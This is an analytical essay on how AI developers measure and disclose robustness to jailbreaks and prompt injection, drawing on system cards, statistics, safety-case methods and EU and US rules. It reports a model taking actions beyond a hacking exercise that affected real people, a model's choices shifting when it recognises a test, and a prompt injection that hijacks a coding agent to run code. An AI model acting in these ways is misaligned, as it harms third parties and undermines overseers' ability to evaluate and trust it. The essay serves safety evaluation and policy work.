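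The September card also reports a more direct measure of wrongly blocked work. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how often each model's safeguards would block them. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Real sessions are a better sample than invented questions, but the result depends on whether the language model identified the defensive sessions correctly.

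OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) separates the evaluations behind each capability rating from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see what each test is for. When OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card in September, it clarified which alignment evaluations it had built after training. This helps readers judge how new those evaluations were to the model. They concern the model's own conduct, but the same information would be just as useful for attack tests.

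Outside tests with safeguards both on and off can find problems that a test of the finished product would miss. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused all requests for help with evading biological screening. But an early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused, so the model itself provided little protection. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the same task.

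The second result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem SecureBio found. It is weaker evidence about other biological requests, because OpenAI knew which task had exposed the weakness. The testers also worked fast, delivering their final report 18 days after they received access on October 26 and four days before the release.

### Why one card's figures don't match the next

Developers have good reasons to replace old tests, but scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one. By September 2026, Anthropic had retired CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, because scores had become too high to distinguish new models. Its system card instead reports results on ExploitGym, which tests a different skill, turning vulnerabilities into working exploits.

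Other tests are close to the same point. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, so a future classifier could do worse on it but not noticeably better. Anthropic also replaced its influence operations test with a broader one. On its test of harmful requests, older models' scores differ from those in previous cards, which Anthropic attributes to "routine evaluation updates". Anthropic rightly prints the older models' new scores beside the latest model's. Readers who compare scores from each model's own launch card may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

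OpenAI's jailbreak section has also changed. The September card lists separate static and multi-turn evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published in October, includes only the multi-turn evaluations. These are more relevant to a persistent attacker, but readers can no longer track the static results from one card to the next.

Differences in configuration cause even more confusion than differences in tests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 5.33% on harmful requests, the highest of five models. On the same requests on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, its failure rate was 0.47%, about the same as Fable 5's and lower than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Anthropic ran both tests without the production safeguards, such as real-time probes, so neither figure measures the full product. Elsewhere in the card, "Fable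 5.1" refers to the model with its cyber classifiers on.

Even scores in the same column can cover different settings. For models that users can run with or without extended thinking, Anthropic combines the results for both. Fable 5.1 is available only with thinking, so its score covers only that setting.

Labels can also be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that runs it had labeled "without thinking" had used thinking. Any difference between those runs and runs with thinking therefore had to come from chance or from something else that had changed. Readers could not have discovered the error from the percentages.

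A dated list of corrections makes such errors less harmful. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic added a change log noting that figures in three sections had the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card also gave the wrong effort setting for a business simulation result. Those errors affected capability tests, but the wrong name on an attack test would be more serious because the two products have different safeguards.

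The grader can also change from row to row. In ExploitGym, each tested model also judges whether it exploited the intended vulnerability. The benchmark's developers validated this kind of check against expert-reviewed transcripts, but a newer model may judge more strictly or more leniently than an older one. Running one fixed judge on all the transcripts would show how much this affects the results.

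### What outsiders found after release

Robustness figures also appear outside system cards, and one of the clearest contradictions involves one of them. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier replaces the user's approval of each action. In August 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic shared a chart showing a 0.00% success rate for prompt injection against Opus 5 in this mode. Trajectory Labs had tested 72 scenarios ten times each. Cherny wrote that layered defenses could reduce unseen attacks to approximately zero.

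The security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) then built a targeted attack, described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. When the user asked for a summary of a website, the attacker could run code on the user's computer. The attack worked in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The blogger doesn't treat this as an average rate for all attacks, and a small sample is enough to show that the weakness exists. If there had been only five attempts and four had worked, the exact 95% confidence interval for this attack's success rate would still start at 28%.

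Both results can be correct. If the 720 attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.42%, but that bound applies only to the vendor's 72 scenarios. For new scenarios of the same kind, the upper bound on the share in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 4.1%. That leaves room for a very weak scenario, and an attacker needs to find only one. But the blog post undermines the claim that unseen attacks almost never work. wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment.

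The outside evidence on Google's models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and uses fixed rules to check whether an attack succeeded. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company benefits from finding weaknesses, but if its claim is correct, a developer could have reported 0% by choosing any other known benchmark.

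A third case concerns a model's own conduct rather than attacks on it. When Mythos 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior. AISI later gave the model hacking exercises with internet access and the cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Wilson interval for that rate is 11% to 35%.

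The nine runs contributed to a change in how Anthropic describes the risk from its models. In July, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". In September, it raised its overall assessment of catastrophic alignment risk to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The runs don't give an attack success rate, because no attacker was involved, or a rate for ordinary users, because the test was unusual.

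A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that this recognition influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages come from a language model's judgment of readings from inside Mythos. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The same uncertainty could apply to attack tests, since an agent that notices that its inbox is artificial might be more suspicious of an injected instruction than it would be in real use.

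### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to leave out some information. Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to every attacker. Privacy also limits what developers can release from real use, and Anthropic says it analyzed its sample of vulnerability-finding traffic with a method that aggregates results to protect users. Anthropic also published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, with a section on the scope of the redactions.

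Developers have also cited the model itself as a reason not to report. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That may justify fewer tests of whether the model could help build weapons. It is a weaker reason to test less for prompt injection, which can harm the users of any agent that handles their email or money.

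These reasons can justify leaving out attack prompts, private conversations and some capability tests, but they don't explain why a developer would publish a percentage without the number of attempts, the number of scenarios or the grader's error rate. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing whether OpenAI's 91.5% came from 200 requests or 20,000.

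## What must a safety case add to a robustness figure?

Even if OpenAI published every count behind its 91.5%, readers would know how well Astra resisted one set of attacks, but not whether it was safe to release. A safety case has to connect the test result to the decision to release Astra in four steps, each supported by its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
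| The test represents real attackers | A threat model, and testers at least as skilled, informed and well funded as the attackers in it | Stronger attackers appear, or they want something the testers never tried to get |
| The deployed system matches the tested one | A record of the model version, safeguards and settings in both | The developer changes a classifier after the test |
| The remaining success rate leads to a tolerable amount of harm | Estimates of how many people attack, how often, and how much damage a success does, with a limit set in advance | The estimates are guesses, or the developer picks the limit after seeing the result |
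| All of this stays true until the next review | Monitoring, repeated tests and a deadline for fixing problems | Someone publishes a jailbreak, and harm follows before the developer reacts |

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If the steps are independent, a developer who is 90% sure of each can be only about 66% sure that they all hold.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a process that covers much of this. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. It then lists the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Next it gathers evidence, such as red-teaming results, and has third parties produce or assess it. Finally, it plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the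 plan are sufficient. The institute also sees value in showing the resulting justification to outsiders and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The developer chooses the requirement, so it could choose an easy one. Writing it down at least lets outsiders object.

### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the institute's five steps to an invented developer. Three of the six researchers who wrote it work at the institute. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a set amount of expected large-scale harm per year. The developer argues that the assistant could add that much only by helping novices cause harm in one particular way, such as by synthesizing a pathogen. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt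 as more than two weeks of work.

The developer's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and daily patches for newly found jailbreaks. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get answers in any order they like, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 against what the unguarded model would give. Each red-teamer's results form a curve that relates hours spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled. Red-teamers keep their accounts throughout the test, but the developer adds time to their hours for each ban they would have received, based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

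A second model turns the extra time into risk. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage per success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long novices persist, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, then

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this risk with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the second case contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.) Safeguards enter through the success curve. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day and needs a total time *E*(*r*) to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, then

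*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*).

In other words, novices make the same progress as before but take longer.

In a hypothetical example, suppose a novice needs answers to 120 requests, makes two requests a day, and has a 10% chance of success once all are answered. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 60 days, and 20% of novices persist that long. If evading safeguards adds half a day per request, it takes 120 days, and only 4% persist. The chance of success per attempt falls from 2% to 0.4%, so with 50 attempts a year, expected successes fall from 1 to 0.2 a year. If novices would succeed 0.05 times a year without any assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.15 expected successes a year.

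The red team's figure of half a day per request indicates a strong defense if few people persist for four months, but not if most do.

The estimate also changes when someone shares a universal jailbreak, because attackers no longer need the extra time. The developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix problems or restrict access within one month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm. That would rule out using it for many prompt injections, since a hijacked agent can leak a user's files in seconds.

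### Where the example is weakest

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's six assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Some are harder to make conservative than others. The model treats the number of attempts as fixed, and the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change it, but a widely reported jailbreak could easily tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. The model also assumes that the assistant changes only time, although good advice might also make a novice more confident or more careful.

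In the example, only expert judgment supports the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's inputs are conservative. The researchers call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still prefer it to no model. That seems right, because a developer who releases an AI system without such estimates relies on the same guesses without writing them down.

The example is strongest on the red team's incentives. The developer pays well for successful evasion and hires nobody who owns its shares, since shareholders would gain from a quick release. The people who build the safeguards never see the test requests. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards in public, the red team gets the description too. Few published attack tests include this much information about why the attackers would try hard.

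### How many incidents to expect

A simpler calculation shows which inputs matter most. Suppose N people attack a service each year, each makes *k* attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *h* of successful attackers go on to cause a harmful incident. If attempts are independent,

expected incidents per year = N × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *h*.

The table uses invented values. Each of the last two columns changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

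| Input | Low | Central | High | Incidents with low value | Incidents with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Share of successful attackers who cause an incident | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.4 | 9.9 |

The central estimate is two incidents a year. With every input at its low value it would be one in 200 years, and with every input at its high value 740 a year, but such coincidences are unlikely. If the four ranges are independent 95% intervals on a logarithmic scale, they combine into an overall factor of about

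exp(√[(ln 10)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²]) ≈ 25,

so the 95% range is roughly 0.08 to 49 incidents a year.

The number of attackers accounts for about half of the combined variance, more than any other input. The attack success rate, the only input that a robustness test measures, contributes 5%. Measuring it perfectly would still leave a range of about 0.09 to 45. A developer in this position would learn more from studying its logs of blocked requests and banned accounts than from running another 10,000 attacks.

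However, the narrow range for the success rate assumes that the test represents real attackers. In Anthropic's September coding test, a stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of 34. If the same happened here, the rate would be 3.4% and the expected number of incidents would be 50 a year, more than any other single change in the table would cause. The success rate is therefore a minor source of uncertainty only if the first step of the safety case holds.

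### What testing alone can't establish

Engineers faced a related problem when they began using computers to control aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a civil airliner's critical systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with exactly that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

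They asked what a tester can conclude after running software for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t* + *t*₀).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion such hours, which takes about 114,000 years. A more favorable starting opinion helps only if it is already strong. A tester who has time for 1,000 hours but needs to show a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe that figure before testing starts.

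Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if software has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't solve the problem, because the returns diminish. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early. The rarer ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini show that total testing time rose almost 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than 4-fold. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can rule that out. A developer who patches one jailbreak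 after another faces the same diminishing returns.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to test quickly. Butler and Finelli found that very low failure rates become measurable when a system rarely has to act and each test takes a fraction of a second. If three million independent attacks all failed, they would support an upper bound of one in a million on the success rate, and an automated attacker can make that many. But someone also has to check the outputs, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the test. And if attackers made ten million attempts a year, a success rate of one in a million would still mean about ten successes.

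### Starting from a cautious belief

Testing alone can't support very strong claims, so engineers have looked for a disciplined way to add what they already know. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which few engineers could defend, but conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial one. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor might state only that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

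For example, suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an attack success rate is at most 0.1%. Before testing, it has confidence θ that the rate is at most 0.01%. In the most pessimistic prior that fits, the good rates are all exactly 0.01% and the bad ones are all just above 0.1%, where they are hardest to detect. After *n* failed attacks, the developer's confidence is

θ(1 − 0.0001)^*n* ÷ [θ(1 − 0.0001)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − 0.001)^*n*].

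| Starting confidence θ | Failed attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary 95% bound, which uses no prior belief, needs 2,995 tests. A well-founded prior belief can therefore save most of the testing, but with a weak one the cautious method needs more tests than the ordinary bound. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a version of the method for self-driving cars, because road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

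θ is hard to justify, and a record of earlier successes gives only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts with no opinion, a development method that has succeeded *n* times in a row has a (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again. After five successful models, the sixth would have an 86% chance of meeting the target, assuming that it is similar and that the developer knows the first five met it.

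Test results are also harder to interpret when the attempts are related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to tests that may not be independent. They found that a record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with a few. One intuitive reason is that a long run of identical results may mean that the tests were all alike, while scattered failures suggest that they varied. They also found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, more failure-free testing eventually lowers it.

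Another option is to release the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small first deployment limits the possible damage and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger deployment. The assessor predicts safe operation only over the next period, rather than trying to prove a tiny failure rate for all time.

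### Why attackers weaken both approaches

All these methods predict future failures from past ones, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that the test inputs must be statistically representative of real use. For an aircraft, this is difficult but possible, because the weather doesn't change in response to flaws in the flight software.

An attacker can reuse whatever works, so the attack success rate can jump after the test. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't protect against this. It estimates the rate pessimistically, but in its basic form it still assumes that the rate stays the same after the test.

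Evidence from earlier models is also weaker, because attackers learn from each release. Staged deployment can limit the damage, but early stages with few incidents don't justify much confidence if serious attackers lack access or are waiting until more people use the product. In Anthropic's public challenge, no one passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two.

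A developer can partly avoid the problem by limiting what a successful attack can do. If ordinary code outside the model blocks any purchase above $100, a shopping agent can't make a larger one even if every injection succeeds. In the safety case, the developer still has to show that the code works and that an attacker can't split a large purchase into many small ones, but those claims are about a few simple rules rather than everything an attacker might write.

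### What the EU code requires

The most detailed rules for this kind of evidence are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Regulators will presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, but under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The underlying duties began in August 2025 and enforcement a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

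The code addresses all four steps of the argument:

- **Attackers.** Tests must match the abilities of the relevant misusers when drawing out what a model can do. Developers must test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, to the extent that their decision depends on those safeguards.
- **The deployed system.** Tests must reflect how people will use the model, including the tools it can access. The developer's report describes each version and how its safeguards differ.
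- **Tolerable harm.** The developer estimates the probability and severity of harm and compares the risk with criteria it has defined. It must add a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around the safeguards.
- **The next review.** The developer lists the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold and updates the report if one occurs. For its most capable models, it must normally update at least every six months.

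Developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. In most cases they need independent outside evaluators as well.

The code is much less specific about statistics. It mentions large enough samples and statistical significance as ways to show that a test is sound, but doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or prescribe a confidence bound. A developer may express its risk estimate as a word, such as "moderate". The public may see little of the evidence, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer publishes only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

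### American rules and the STREAM standard

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify how to report uncertainty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, and an Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls on organizations to document the limits on how well a system's performance generalizes beyond the conditions in which they developed it.

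For the figures themselves, the most specific guidance is a voluntary standard from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Among other things, it should give:

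- the number of test items and of runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
- how an automated grader compares with human graders or other automated ones
- which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer decided this before the test
- how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

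Most of these would be just as useful for attack tests. But STREAM covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. None of its criteria concerns how many attempts an attacker had or whether the attacks adapted to the safeguards. It also assesses only the reporting, so a report on a dangerous model could earn a perfect score.

### Would fuller disclosure help attackers?

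Publishing some details would clearly help attackers. They could start from a list of the attack types that nearly worked, and if they knew how many suspicious requests trigger a ban, they could stop before reaching that number. This is not a reason to withhold figures such as sample sizes and grader error rates.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organizations, so this would often extend existing practice. Under the EU code, the regulator similarly receives a full report and everyone else receives a summary.

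The drawback of confidential disclosure is that the public has to trust the auditor. A sentence such as "an outside expert reviewed our tests" is almost worthless if the expert saw only the summary or depends on the developer for income. The EU code's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone with a financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. When evaluators test a model after release, the code also normally allows the developer to delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Auditors should state what they saw, what they recalculated and whether they agreed with the conclusion.

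### Cost, false precision and tuning to the test

Reporting existing results takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria, and many needed only a few sentences. Gathering new evidence takes much more time and money, especially for human labels and outside red-teaming. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is a long time when companies are racing to release models. The code also allows smaller companies to provide less detail. A developer short of time or money may reasonably run fewer tests on a low-risk product, but it has little excuse for omitting the sample size of a test it has already run.

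The worry about false precision is more serious. "Two incidents a year" sounds like a measurement, although most of the inputs in the example were guesses. A developer could pick favorable guesses and present the result as science. But a developer who writes "low risk" instead is still relying on guesses, and readers can't see them. If the developer publishes the inputs and the full range, readers can see that 0.08 to 49 incidents a year doesn't support a claim of less than one, and they can substitute their own estimate of the number of attackers. When the range is too wide to guide a decision, the developer should say so and rely more on limiting the damage.

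Finally, requiring a metric gives developers an incentive to improve the metric instead of the system. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests to make its diesel cars look cleaner than they were. If a law set a maximum attack success rate on a named benchmark, developers could train on similar attacks and pass without making their systems much safer against other kinds.

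This is a good argument against a fixed pass mark on a public test, but not against disclosure. Rules can require developers to describe their methods and report every relevant result, while outside testers choose attacks that the developers haven't seen. When outside evaluators test a model after release, the EU code also bars the developer from training on the inputs and outputs of those tests without the evaluators' permission. Developers could still learn which evaluators are easiest to satisfy and hire those, so the code requires them to explain their choice of evaluator.
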